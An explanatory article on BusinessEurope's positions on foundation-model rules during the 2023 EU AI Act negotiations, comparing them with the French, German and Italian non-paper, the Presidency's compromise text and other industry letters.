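# BusinessEurope and the rules for foundation models in the 2023 EU AI Act negotiations

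## BusinessEurope's position before the dispute over foundation models, 2021 to mid-2023

BusinessEurope is a Brussels-based confederation of national business federations that represents employers and industry before the EU institutions. In 2022 and 2023, while those institutions negotiated the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, BusinessEurope argued that the law should regulate particular uses of AI rather than the general-purpose models that support them. The governments of France, Germany and Italy took a similar position on models in November 2023, near the end of the negotiations.

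### The organisation, the procedure and the terms

On its page for the *Joint industry statement on the EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act* (2023), BusinessEurope says it speaks for enterprises of all sizes in 36 European countries, whose national federations are its direct members. Its June 2023 newsletter gives the number of federations as 40. They include Germany's BDI, France's MEDEF and Italy's Confindustria. Some of the companies these federations represent develop AI, but many more presumably buy it or build it into cars, machines and insurance policies, and the two groups do not always want the same rules. A common position therefore requires a good deal of internal bargaining, which does not always produce full agreement. Confindustria, for example, entered a reservation in November 2023.

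The AI Act went through the EU's ordinary legislative procedure. The European Commission drafts a proposal, and the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, made up of national ministers, each adopt a position on it. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council then meet in a trilogue, a series of closed sessions that the Commission also attends, to agree on a single text. Both institutions must approve that text before it becomes law. The government holding the Council's rotating six-month presidency negotiates on behalf of all 27 member states. Outside groups can read and respond to the three starting texts, but once a trilogue begins they depend largely on leaks and private contacts.

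A foundation model is a model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks, such as the language model behind a chatbot. A general-purpose AI (GPAI) system is a usable product built on such a model, such as the chatbot itself. The Act classes a system as high-risk according to its use. For example, an AI system that an employer uses to screen job applicants is subject to the Act's heavier duties on testing, documentation and human oversight. During the negotiations, the Council used the term "GPAI systems" and Parliament used "foundation models". The final Act calls foundation models "general-purpose AI models", as the International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* (2024) explains.

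### The three starting texts

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose AI. It banned a few practices, put heavy duties on high-risk systems, required some disclosure (such as telling chatbot users that they were talking to a machine) and put no requirements on most other AI. A system could be high-risk because it was a product, or a safety component of one, that already needed third-party testing under the EU safety laws in Annex II, such as those for machinery and medical devices. It could also be high-risk because its purpose fell under Annex III, a list of sensitive areas that included hiring, education, credit scoring and policing. Either way, the classification depended on what the provider intended the system to do, so a model with no particular purpose fitted neither category.

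The Council set out to close that gap. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), one proposal under the Czech presidency of late 2022 would have put all the obligations of high-risk systems on high-risk general-purpose AI (GPAI). The general approach, the position that ministers adopted on 6 December 2022, was more cautious. Its Article 4b covered GPAI systems that "may be used" as high-risk systems or as components of them. These systems would have to meet requirements written for high-risk AI, but only once the Commission had adopted an implementing act, which is secondary legislation that fills in the detail of a law already in force. According to the Council of the EU's press release on the general approach (2022), the Commission would first have to consult and carry out a detailed impact assessment. It would also have to take account of technical feasibility and of how the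 supply chain works. Under Article 4c, a provider that in good faith ruled out all high-risk uses in its instructions would be exempt from Article 4b.

Critics of the industry also disliked this, for the opposite reason. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained in *Byte by byte* (2023) that the Council had postponed the hard questions after heavy lobbying by large technology companies that wanted the burden of compliance to fall on "downstream deployers", the firms that use someone else's model.

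OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a week before the ministers' vote. Members of Parliament had been arguing about general-purpose AI since the summer, and according to Corporate Europe Observatory, the furore over the chatbot intensified that debate. Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023). IAPP's *European Parliament vote pushes AI Act significant step forward* reported that the first trilogue was due the same evening.

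Parliament's text included a new Article 28b, which, Taylor Wessing notes, brought the term "foundation model" into the draft law for the first time and imposed duties whatever the model's risk category. It made no difference whether the provider sold the model on its own, embedded it in a product or gave it away under an open-source licence. Before putting a foundation model on the market, the provider would have to:

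- work with independent experts to find and reduce the harm it could reasonably foresee to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, to the environment, or to democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks that remained;
- use only datasets subject to appropriate data governance, which meant checking the sources for suitability and bias;
- reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, safety and cybersecurity, and test for them;
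- limit energy use and waste;
- write technical documentation and instructions clear enough for downstream companies to meet their own obligations;
- set up a quality management system;
- register the model in an EU database.

Providers of generative models, which produce text, images, audio or video, would also have to disclose that content came from a machine, build in safeguards against illegal output, and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

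Parliament imposed these duties without classing foundation models as high-risk systems. Its reason, given in the recitals (the explanatory passages at the start of an EU law), was that a company that builds on someone else's model has little control over how the developer made it. Parliament did not think it was abandoning the Commission's design. Its rules "follow a risk-based approach", in SCL's summary, and Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) also found the concept unchanged from 2021. The business federations all called for a risk-based Act, but their opponents used the same phrase. The two sides disagreed over whether a model can carry risk before anyone has decided what to use it for.

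### The position paper of 2021

BusinessEurope first responded to the Commission in detail on 27 October 2021, in the position paper *The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act)*. The federation was broadly supportive. It welcomed the risk-based approach and shared the aim that AI should be safe, lawful and in line with fundamental rights. It also welcomed the Commission's plan to let companies check their own compliance in many cases and demonstrate it through harmonised technical standards.

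BusinessEurope's objections concerned scope. It found the definition of an AI system too broad and preferred one from the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which centred on systems that display intelligent behaviour and act with some autonomy. The definition mattered because the Commission's draft counted statistical methods as AI techniques and could therefore cover a lot of ordinary software. On high-risk systems, BusinessEurope asked for classification rules consistent with the product laws in Annex II, objective criteria for applying Annex III, and regulation only where someone had demonstrated "a clear regulatory gap".

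General-purpose AI is not among the paper's key messages, unsurprisingly, since the Commission had proposed nothing on it. But one key message is relevant to the later argument. BusinessEurope wanted the Act to reassess who is responsible for what along the AI value chain (the companies from the developer of a model to the user of a finished product), so that each duty would fall on a company able to fulfil it. This principle does not by itself favour developers, because only they can fulfil some duties, such as checking the training data.

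### The statement of November 2022

The *BusinessEurope Statement on Potential AI Act General Approach* (2022) contains the federation's first lengthy objection to rules for general-purpose AI and its clearest complaint about the high-risk rules. It is dated 30 November 2022, six days before the ministers' vote and, by coincidence, the day of ChatGPT's release. The French, German and Italian governments set out their own position almost a year later in a non-paper, an informal negotiating document.

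BusinessEurope first praised the Council for narrowing the definition of AI and adding the idea of autonomy to it, which brought the text closer to the work of the OECD. The OECD is a group of mostly rich countries whose 2019 recommendation on AI many governments follow. BusinessEurope also welcomed the Council's compromise on high-risk systems, which tried to avoid "blanket classification". But the federation was "gravely troubled" by the overall direction of the Act, which it expected to significantly limit the uptake of AI in Europe. It also thought the Council could have done more with more time.

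BusinessEurope had three objections to the high-risk rules. First, the categories were still broad and overlapped with areas that product-safety law already regulated comprehensively. A maker of medical devices, for example, already has to show that its product is safe before selling it, and would now face further requirements for any AI inside. Second, Annex III could be interpreted too broadly and gave no clear method for deciding what was high-risk. Third, under the Council's compromise, a system listed in Annex III would escape the high-risk label if its output was "purely accessory" to a decision, but the Commission would define that term only later, in an implementing act. BusinessEurope objected that companies could not invest with any certainty while they waited. It asked the Council to seek a compromise with Parliament that gave an unequivocal way to identify high-risk uses without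 relying on secondary legislation.

This last request is hard to meet because a fixed list is unequivocal but includes harmless cases, and the exemption that BusinessEurope had just praised introduced the vagueness.

BusinessEurope objected more bluntly to broad regulation of general-purpose AI (GPAI) systems, writing that it "defies the logic of the risk-based approach" and departed from the Commission's own draft. The federation predicted that Europe would be cut off from systems that use GPAI in high-risk areas and left with a differentiated market for AI products. It also said the effect on open-source software was unknown. It therefore called for an impact assessment, in full consultation with all stakeholders, that would address how to divide responsibilities and information fairly among the companies in the GPAI supply chain.

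The argument had some force as a criticism of Article 4b. Almost any general-purpose system could be used for something high-risk, so the words "may be used" attached duties to possible rather than actual uses, and the Commission's 2021 impact assessment had accompanied a proposal without such rules. The prediction about market access is harder to judge because BusinessEurope offered no figures or examples. It could have come true through Article 4c, for example, if a developer had forbidden high-risk uses to avoid the requirements and European hospitals or banks had then had to do without its system.

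The Council had, however, partly granted the request for an impact assessment, since Article 4b could not take effect without one. The remaining dispute was about timing. The Council meant to legislate first and study the consequences afterwards, while BusinessEurope, to judge by its dislike of implementing acts elsewhere in the statement, wanted the study first. The federation attacked *broad* regulation of GPAI and asked for a fair division of duties, which leaves room for some obligations on developers.

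Member federations took up the statement at once. The Confederation of Industry of the Czech Republic, whose government was then chairing the Council, had already published an open letter asking ministers for more time. On 1 December it posted the BusinessEurope statement (2022) with a note calling the high-risk classification and the inclusion of GPAI "key obstacles". The confederation added that all major European business federations and associations had endorsed BusinessEurope's position, though the statement lists no endorsers.

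### From February to October 2023

After the Council settled its position, the lobbying moved to Parliament. On 23 February 2023, BusinessEurope and 13 other organisations urged the members drafting Parliament's text to take more time and to keep to the original risk-based approach (*Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act*, 2023). The signatories included the associations of Europe's carmakers, insurers, machine-tool builders and medical technology makers, and software groups such as BSA. They wanted a definition of AI in line with the OECD's, no overlap with existing legislation, and only "truly high-risk" uses in Annex III. They also wanted responsibilities to be properly allocated along the value chain, with freedom to settle them by contract.

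The joint statement mentions neither general-purpose AI nor foundation models, even though ChatGPT had been out for three months. The list of signatories may partly explain the omission. Carmakers and manufacturers of garden machinery were more immediately concerned about double regulation of their own products. Contractual freedom did matter for models, however, because a large developer could use it to pass obligations on to a smaller customer.

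There is little public record of BusinessEurope's position on foundation models in the months after Parliament's vote. On 20 June 2023, six days after the vote, BusinessEurope's message to the European Council (2023), the summit of national leaders, mentioned AI in half a sentence, which said the leaders should "promote a risk-based approach to AI regulation". Earlier that month, the presidents of the member federations had met in Madrid and presented their priorities to Spain's economy minister, whose government was about to take over the Council presidency and conduct the trilogue. The newsletter's report of the meeting lists those priorities as competitiveness, less regulation, the single market and energy, with no mention of AI.

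National members were more specific. In June, Polish Confederation Lewiatan's *AI Act Trilogue Recommendations* (2023) went through the competing texts provision by provision. Lewiatan agreed with Parliament and the Council that whoever puts an ordinary AI system to a high-risk use should be responsible for compliance, because that company often decides the system's purpose. For one recital on foundation models, it preferred Parliament's wording, which excluded narrower pre-trained models from the definition. In September, Germany's BDI published its preferences for the final text in *Towards innovation-open AI-regulation* (2023).

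On 29 September 2023 fifteen associations, led by the technology lobby CCIA Europe, published the most direct industry intervention of the autumn, a *Joint industry call for a risk-based AI Act that truly fosters innovation* (2023). They asked negotiators to regulate GPAI systems and foundation models only "if used for high-risk applications", and to let developers forbid such uses or limit their liability for what third parties did. CCIA Europe described the principle in its press release, *AI Act* (2023), as regulating high-risk applications and not "the underlying technology as such". BusinessEurope had argued for something very close to this in November 2022, but it did not sign the letter. Only four of the February signatories signed again (AFNUM, BSA, Infobalt and ITI), all from the digital sector. The carmakers, insurers and machine builders were absent too. Neither document gives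 a reason for these absences, and a missing signature is weak evidence of disagreement.

BusinessEurope's next message to the European Council, dated 19 October 2023, was again general. The federation wrote that complex approval procedures and a risk-averse bias in policy were holding back biotechnology and AI in Europe more than any lack of public money. It wanted the EU to shift from regulating digitalisation to helping digital production grow. The message also listed pending laws that BusinessEurope wanted finished, including the Net Zero Industry Act and the Critical Raw Materials Act. The AI Act was not on the list, although the next political trilogue on it was five days away.

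## The deadlock of October and November 2023 and the French, German and Italian paper

### The two-tier plan and the walkout

The fourth trilogue on the AI Act took place on 24 October 2023. A week earlier, in a Council of the European Union note titled *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the Spanish Presidency had listed foundation models among the subjects for "high-level political guidance". Negotiators would discuss possible compromises on them without draft wording. The Presidency planned to write the legal text afterwards, get a new mandate from the member states' ambassadors and finish at the next trilogue, on 6 December.

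The compromise under discussion had two tiers. All foundation models would have basic duties, such as documentation, and the most capable would have further ones, such as outside testing. The Commission had suggested this orally at the trilogue of 2 and 3 October, according to Open Future's *Commission proposes a "two tier compromise solution" for foundation models* (2023). The Presidency's version for 24 October added a third tier for widely used GPAI systems and identified "very capable" models by the computing power used to train them, according to the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023).

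Parliament would have given up its plan to put all the duties of Article 28b on every foundation model, and the Council would have accepted duties on models themselves, which its 2022 text lacked. Taylor Wessing notes that the heavier duties would have fallen mainly on the leading AI companies, most of them from outside Europe. Agence Europe's *Despite progress on foundation models, negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament* reports that the session made progress, but Morgan Lewis' *European trilogue session on EU AI Act concludes with questions remaining* (2023) points out that negotiators still had no criteria for calling a model "high impact".

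Under the Presidency's draft of 5 November, all providers would have had to document what their models could and could not do and show that they complied with copyright law, according to Taylor Wessing. Providers of the most powerful models would also have had to register them, assess their systemic risks (roughly, large-scale harm to society) and submit to audits. The Presidency wanted the Commission to define "most powerful" within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, while Parliament wanted the definition in the Act itself. On 7 November the Presidency also proposed giving the Commission exclusive power to investigate compliance with certain duties on foundation models and to enforce them, according to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023).

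The talks broke down that same week, at a technical meeting on Friday 10 November (Taylor Wessing gives the date as the 9th). IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* reports that France and Germany said they wanted the whole approach to foundation models retracted, and that Parliament's representatives ended the meeting early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, told IAPP that when he left the room he would have given the Act at most a 10% chance. Taylor Wessing also counts Italy among the objectors, but Mangin's *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* mentions "several Member States, including France and Germany". Italy's part in the breakdown is therefore less certain than its part in the paper that followed.

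### The non-paper of 18 November

France, Germany and Italy circulated their joint position on Saturday 18 November, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. Their non-paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, supported a comprehensive law on AI systems but argued that the risks come from how people apply AI and not from "the technology itself". The three governments therefore asked for the law to distinguish clearly between models and GPAI systems and to regulate the systems. Under this approach, Meyer (2023) wrote in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, the law would cover OpenAI's ChatGPT but not GPT-4, the model behind it.

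For foundation models, the governments opposed "un-tested norms" and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The codes could follow principles that the G7 countries had agreed in their Hiroshima process on AI, and Article 69 of the draft Act, which encouraged voluntary codes. The governments also rejected a two-tier approach in a single sentence, without giving a separate reason. Their main argument presumably explains this, since a model's capability cannot justify extra duties if all the risk comes from its use. But they also wanted the codes to ensure "the security of the foundation models against abuse", and so conceded that developers have to deal with some problems in the model itself.

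"Mandatory self-regulation" sounds like a contradiction, and the mandatory part was small. Every developer of a foundation model would have to write a model card, a document describing the model, and make it available. The card would explain how the model works, what it can do and where its limits lie. The governments gave examples from current industry practice:

- the number of parameters, the numerical values that a model learns in training;
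- the intended use and potential limitations;
- the results of studies on bias;
- red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, as a security assessment.

The content would follow "best practices within the developers community", so developers would largely decide how much they had to disclose. The non-paper did not require them to fix the problems their tests revealed.

An AI governance body "could" help to write guidelines and check the model cards. Companies would have an easy way to report a developer that broke the code, and the authority would publish suspected violations. At first, bad publicity would be the only penalty. Sanctions could follow after an observation period of unspecified length if developers had repeatedly broken the transparency requirements and failed to correct the breaches. An analysis and impact assessment would first have to identify what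 had gone wrong and how best to address it.

This order of events fits the objection to untested norms, because the governments wanted to see which failures occurred before they chose penalties. That is a reasonable way to regulate a technology that nobody yet knew how to evaluate well. Its weakness is that the observation period would count only breaches of transparency requirements, so a developer could publish an accurate model card for a dangerous model without risking a sanction.

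Press accounts of the proposal differ from its text. A Reuters report in Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023) described the commitments as voluntary, and binding only on the providers that signed up. It also said the governments argued that lighter rules for small European providers would make customers trust them less. The non-paper requires a model card for each foundation model and does not contain that argument. Reuters may have seen a different version.

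Voss replied that Parliament could not accept the proposal. In a post that Meyer quotes, he wrote that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to include duties on transparency, cybersecurity and information, which were exactly the duties Parliament wanted in the Act.

### The governments' reasons

In public, the governments mostly talked about competitiveness. On 30 October the economy ministers Adolfo Urso of Italy, Robert Habeck of Germany and Bruno Le Maire of France met industry representatives in Rome. Their joint press release, which the Italian Embassy in Paris reproduced in *Italia, Germania e Francia rafforzano la cooperazione sull'intelligenza artificiale*, committed them to cutting "unnecessary administrative burdens on Companies that would hinder Europe's ability to innovate". The non-paper repeats that phrase almost word for word. Habeck also said in Rome that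 the Act should set rules "where specific risks arise in application". The ministers had announced most of the argument eleven days before the walkout, although commentators called the events of November a U-turn.

Germany gave the fullest explanation. Its spokesperson in Brussels said Germany and France thought regulating foundation models "too much too early" would inhibit innovation, according to TIME's *E.U.'s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members*. Habeck feared rules that very large companies could comply with but smaller ones could not, and gave the German developer Aleph Alpha as an example. The government was also a prospective customer of Aleph Alpha. The digital minister, Volker Wissing, hoped the federal administration would soon use a system that the state of Baden-Württemberg ran on the company's technology.

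In France, Le Maire said that "before regulating, we must innovate", and named Mistral AI, a start-up founded in April 2023, as promising. The French representation in Brussels was more guarded and told TIME that France had always defended proportionate regulation that also protected fundamental rights. During its presidency in 2022, however, France had pushed the Council towards duties for general-purpose AI.

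Italy's reasons are the least clear. Its representation did not answer TIME's questions before publication. In Rome, Urso spoke of a "shared vision" and of working "hand-in-hand with industry", but did not mention foundation models. No Italian counterpart to Mistral or Aleph Alpha appears in press accounts of the dispute.

Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), and it argued in its lobby papers that the law should regulate applications, not models. Mistral's main lobbyist was Cédric O, President Macron's former digital minister, who also owned part of the company. O and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, sat on a French government committee on generative AI. In October O warned that the Act could "kill" Mistral, TIME reports.

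The claim that this lobbying changed the governments' position is an inference. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the two start-ups "tipped the scales", Taylor Wessing wrote of pressure from national AI companies, and Meyer more cautiously called domestic motives likely. The closest thing to direct evidence comes from another French founder, Stanislas Polu of Dust, who wrote after a dinner with Macron of saying something one week and seeing the state announce a measure based on it the next. But ministers who wanted a European AI industry had their own reasons to listen. After Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft in February 2024, Green MEPs asked the Commission to examine whether the start-up had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying, but this was not established.

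Aleph Alpha's public positions were also less consistent than simple accounts of its lobbying suggest. Its chief executive, Jonas Andrulis, said in October that foundational technology needed no regulation "at all". Yet on 24 October the company and the European AI Forum issued a joint statement that did not oppose tiers in principle. The statement proposed that all foundation models be documented and red-teamed internally, and that closed models also be tested by outsiders before release. The non-paper proposed lighter requirements for developers than this statement did.

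### The Presidency's compromise of 28 November

The Commission offered a compromise on 19 November, one day after the non-paper. Its text replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", required model cards and kept a second tier for the most powerful models. TIME described this tier as a non-binding code of conduct, while Taylor Wessing also mentioned additional monitoring obligations. MEPs discussed the text with Council and Commission officials on 21 November without reaching agreement.

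A technical meeting on 27 November also ended without progress, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. Parliament's negotiators were willing to accept a code of conduct if it came with basic obligations. For models with systemic risk, they wanted binding rules on cybersecurity, evaluation and environmental impact. The Presidency said it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct.

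The text it sent to the ambassadors the next day did go beyond them. Document 16097/23, another Council of the European Union note titled *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), was a request to member states for a revised mandate, not yet a Council position. It defined a GPAI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be integrated into many downstream systems. The definition applied however a company released the model, but it did not cover research and prototyping before release.

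Every provider of such a model would have to:

- evaluate it with standardised, state-of-the-art methods;
- keep technical documentation of its training, testing and evaluation results;
- give companies that build on it enough information to understand its limits and meet their own obligations;
- adopt a policy to respect EU copyright law, including rights holders' opt-outs from data mining;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content;
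- mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that machines can detect them.

A second tier covered models "with systemic risk". A model would fall into this tier if it had "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matched or exceeded the most advanced models, or if its reach gave it a significant impact on the EU market. The AI Office, a new body within the Commission, could also add an equivalent model. The draft presumed high-impact capabilities if training took more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), which a supercomputer performing 10¹⁸ operations a second would need about three years to complete. It presumed significant reach if a model had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

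Negotiators had considered compute thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁶, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, and the Presidency chose the highest, which was the most favourable to developers. The European AI Forum had already objected that compute does not indicate risk, and that any fixed number would need constant updating and be easy to evade. The draft partly addressed this objection by letting the Commission update both thresholds and designate further models based on their size, training data, cost and benchmark results. A provider whose model met either threshold would have to notify the Commission within two weeks, but could argue that the model exceptionally posed no systemic risk. A popular model of modest ability could meet the user threshold, even though the draft defined systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities.

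Providers in the second tier would also have to assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack, and help the Commission with codes of practice.

These codes were a way to comply. The Commission would invite providers to help write one, with support from civil society, and could then approve it. A provider that followed an approved code would be presumed to meet the duties the code covered. A provider that did not follow one would have to show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. Under the non-paper, by contrast, the code would have been the main source of a developer's duties.

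The Presidency also kept rules for GPAI systems, as the three governments wanted. If a customer could use a system directly for a high-risk purpose, its provider would have to list such uses and meet adapted high-risk requirements, which the Commission would specify later. A provider that wanted to exclude those uses would need technical safeguards, such as blocking certain prompts. Under the Council's 2022 text, the provider only had to exclude them in good faith in the instructions.

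| | Non-paper, 18 November | Presidency text, 28 November |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Codes of conduct, with a mandatory model card | Duties in the Act, with codes as a way to comply |
| Tiers | None | Extra duties for models with systemic risk |
| Documentation | Based on developers' best practices | Minimum contents in annexes |
| Copyright and training data | No provision | Copyright policy and public summary |
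| Supervision | A governance body that "could" check model cards | Exclusive Commission powers, including access to models |
| Sanctions | Possible after an observation period and impact assessment | Fines after a delay, provisionally one year |

The three governments won several concessions on the details. The Presidency described the obligations as "very limited", planned a recital on model cards, delayed the fines and left their maximum blank. It dropped Parliament's demand for independent experts and registration. It only asked member states whether the codes might cover energy use and whether open-source models without systemic risk should be exempt. Companies that built on a model could complain about its provider, much as the non-paper had suggested.

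The Presidency, however, refused to give way on the main dispute. Developers would have legal duties regardless of how anyone used their models, and developers of more capable models would have more of them. The Commission could require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if an evaluation raised serious concern about systemic risk. Sanctions could be imposed without first proving that self-regulation had failed.

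The ambassadors discussed the text on 1 December. France still wanted "regulated self-regulation", Table.Media (2023) reported, while other countries were somewhat more flexible. The Presidency was confident that it could bring all three governments back behind a common Council mandate before the trilogue of 6 December.

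## BusinessEurope's statement of 29 November 2023 and how far it matched the three governments

BusinessEurope's *The AI Act’s Final Stretch* (2023) appeared on 29 November, one day after the Presidency sent its compromise to the ambassadors and a week before the next trilogue. The two-page statement, subtitled "Regulating AI Cannot be Rushed", criticises the proposals for foundation models and general-purpose AI but offers no alternative text.

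### The federation's objections

BusinessEurope wanted the negotiators to decide what they were regulating before they discussed any requirements. This was reasonable, since the drafts of that autumn used "foundation model", "GPAI model" and "GPAI system" for overlapping things, and the main term had changed only ten days earlier. The federation also complained that negotiators spoke of "final", "upstream" and "downstream" providers, although the Act had no strict legal definition of these roles. Without one, a company could not be sure which role it had and therefore which duties applied to it.

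BusinessEurope was "alarmed" by the content of the proposals, which in its view had "emerged abruptly and seemingly without much consultation" of governments, MEPs, industry or civil society. This was partly true. The tier for models with systemic risk was only weeks old, and the ambassadors had three days to study the text of 28 November before discussing it. But Parliament had voted for duties on foundation models in June, and BusinessEurope had objected to rules for general-purpose AI a year earlier. The statement does not identify the draft it criticises, so the complaint is hard to check.

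BusinessEurope predicted that the rush would produce requirements that most AI developers and users could not meaningfully comply with. It also expected less competition and a weaker incentive to develop models, but gave no figures. The Presidency's text does not fit the prediction well, because its duties on models applied only to the companies that provide them, and the upper tier covered even fewer companies. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, estimated that about ten providers would fall into the top tier under discussion in October, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Smaller companies might have suffered indirectly, for example if a developer had withdrawn its model from Europe, but BusinessEurope did not explain how they would be harmed.

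BusinessEurope repeated its 2022 position that the "context of usage and application" should determine safety requirements. But it said the Act had to keep an obligation to give the next company in the value chain the information it needs to comply. A company that builds on someone else's model usually has to get that information from the model's developer, so BusinessEurope's position still implied some obligations for developers.

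BusinessEurope objected to the term "systemic risk" on legal drafting grounds. The draft Act already used "risk", "serious risk" and "significant risk", with separate notions in Articles 3, 65 and 67, and BusinessEurope feared that another term would confuse companies. It asked for consistency with the Market Surveillance Regulation, the EU law under which national authorities check products already on sale. Negotiators could have met this objection by improving the definitions, without removing the upper tier.

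BusinessEurope's last concern was the EU's ongoing revision of the Product Liability Directive, which is separate from the AI Act. The directive lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was negligent, and the revised version would cover AI systems. The federation called the resulting rules disproportionately strict and expected the added risk of lawsuits to be especially noticeable for general-purpose AI.

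### Comparison with the non-paper

The three governments had circulated their non-paper eleven days earlier, so BusinessEurope had time to endorse it. The statement does not mention it.

| | BusinessEurope, 29 November | Italy, France and Germany, 18 November |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for duties | Context of use | Application of AI systems |
| Definitions | Agree them before any requirements | Should be "clear and precise" |
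| Information for other companies | An obligation to provide what they need to comply | Mandatory model cards based on developers' best practices |
| Upper tier for some models | "Systemic risk" is "problematic" | Opposed |
| Codes of conduct | No mention | Main source of developers' duties |
| Sanctions | No mention | None at first |
| Product liability | Too strict for AI developers | No mention |
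| Presidency's work | No mention | Welcome, in two places |

The two positions overlap most on principle. Both call for regulating uses and for developers to give information to the companies that build on their models. They differ on the standard for that information. Under the non-paper, common practice among developers would shape the model card. BusinessEurope wanted the recipient to have enough information to meet its own obligations, which could require a developer to disclose more than was customary.

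BusinessEurope and the three governments also disagreed about the Act's design. The Commission had modelled the Act on the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common template for product-safety laws, in which manufacturers check their products against technical standards before selling them. Italy, France and Germany thought European standards under this framework could support their approach. BusinessEurope wrote that "bolting" AI to the framework had caused several of the Act's problems, although in 2021 it had welcomed the use of harmonised standards.

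BusinessEurope did not explain in the statement why it left out self-regulation. Its members may have been unable to agree on it, or companies that buy models may have wanted something firmer than a code of conduct. According to a footnote, Confindustria "has not found a common position among its members" on the issues in the paper. The footnote gives no details of who disagreed or about what, but the statement cannot count as the agreed view of Italian industry, even though Italy's government had signed the non-paper.

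### Other industry letters of that month

Germany's BDI and France's MEDEF, both members of BusinessEurope, were more direct. Table.Media reported on 17 November that they had written to the negotiators to oppose two-tier regulation of foundation models and GPAI. The non-paper, which also rejects a two-tier approach, followed a day later. The letter may have influenced the non-paper, but France and Germany had already changed course by 10 November, when they asked for the whole approach to be retracted, a week before the letter was reported.

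A letter on the website of CIP, the Portuguese business confederation, may or may not be the same one. Its text names no signatories, so it cannot be reliably attributed to BDI and MEDEF. The letter, *Europe needs proportionate regulation to be a leader in AI research*, is addressed to two commissioners, Parliament's lead negotiators and the Spanish Presidency. It objects to outside testing regardless of risk and to the tier for "GPAI at scale", which dates it to the debate that began in October. The signatories wanted the law to regulate uses, covering GPAI only in high-risk applications, but they also accepted that it should set the aim of addressing new risks from "new model capabilities", with experts to work out which models to cover.

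Only one of the main European industry statements that month openly supported the governments. DigitalEurope's *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance*, dated 23 November 2023, backed "recent moves by Member States" to limit the rules for foundation models to transparency. DigitalEurope, the digital industry's European association, signed it with 32 other associations. These included Germany's Bitkom, France's Numeum and Italy's Anitec-Assinform, so at least part of Italian industry did take a side. DigitalEurope's members include Airbus, Ericsson, SAP, Apple and Google, according to The Hindu's *Businesses, tech groups warn EU against over-regulating AI foundation models*.

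DigitalEurope warned that a company with 50 employees could pay well over €300,000 to bring a single AI-enabled product to market under the Act. The figure comes from a study for the Commission's original impact assessment and is the cost to the company that sells the product. Exempting the developer of the underlying model would not reduce that cost, and could increase it if the smaller company had to do more of the testing.

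The European Round Table for Industry (2023), a forum of 60 chief executives and chairs of large companies, called stricter obligations for foundation models inconsistent with a risk-based law in its letter of 24 November. It still wanted providers "obliged to share" information about their training data, data processing, parameters and evaluation tests. The letter did not mention the three governments. Six technology associations, including BSA and CCIA Europe, took a similar position on 27 November in a second *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act*, which had the same title as the February letter. They asked for a formal mechanism for sharing information about a model's capabilities and limitations, and argued that the criteria for "high impact" models had no clear link to risk.

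National technology groups differed too. In October Bitkom (2023) and Numeum had rejected any requirements on foundation models "per se". On 30 November the German AI Association (2023) welcomed efforts to find a middle way between the three governments and Parliament. BusinessEurope's statement is similar to those of the Round Table and the technology associations, which opposed most duties on models but wanted the law to guarantee a flow of information.

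### Regulating uses or models: a CV-screening tool

Suppose a small company builds a tool that ranks job applicants, using a language model from a much larger developer, and sells the tool to employers. The tool would be high-risk, so under every version of the law the small company would have to meet the Act's heavier duties, and employers would have duties when using it. The positions differed on what the model's developer would have to do.

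Suppose also that the company's tests show the tool gives lower scores to applicants who took a career break to raise children. If the law regulated only uses, the company would have to solve this alone. It could change its instructions to the model, remove the relevant lines from each CV or, if the developer allowed it, train the model further. It could not inspect the original training data or correct the model for everyone else. If these changes failed, it would have to find another model or give up the product. BusinessEurope's proposal would help somewhat, because the developer would have to give the company the information it needed to comply.

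Under the self-regulation the three governments proposed, the small company could check whether the developer's model card mentioned the bias, and report the developer if the card left out a known problem. But publishing an accurate card would not oblige the developer to remove the bias.

The Presidency's text would give the company more reliable information, because the Commission could enforce the developer's duties to evaluate and document the model. But only providers of models with systemic risk would have to mitigate risks, and unfair scoring in a hiring tool might not count as systemic. Parliament's Article 28b came closest to requiring a repair. It would have made every developer check its data for bias and reduce foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, but the compromise dropped these requirements.

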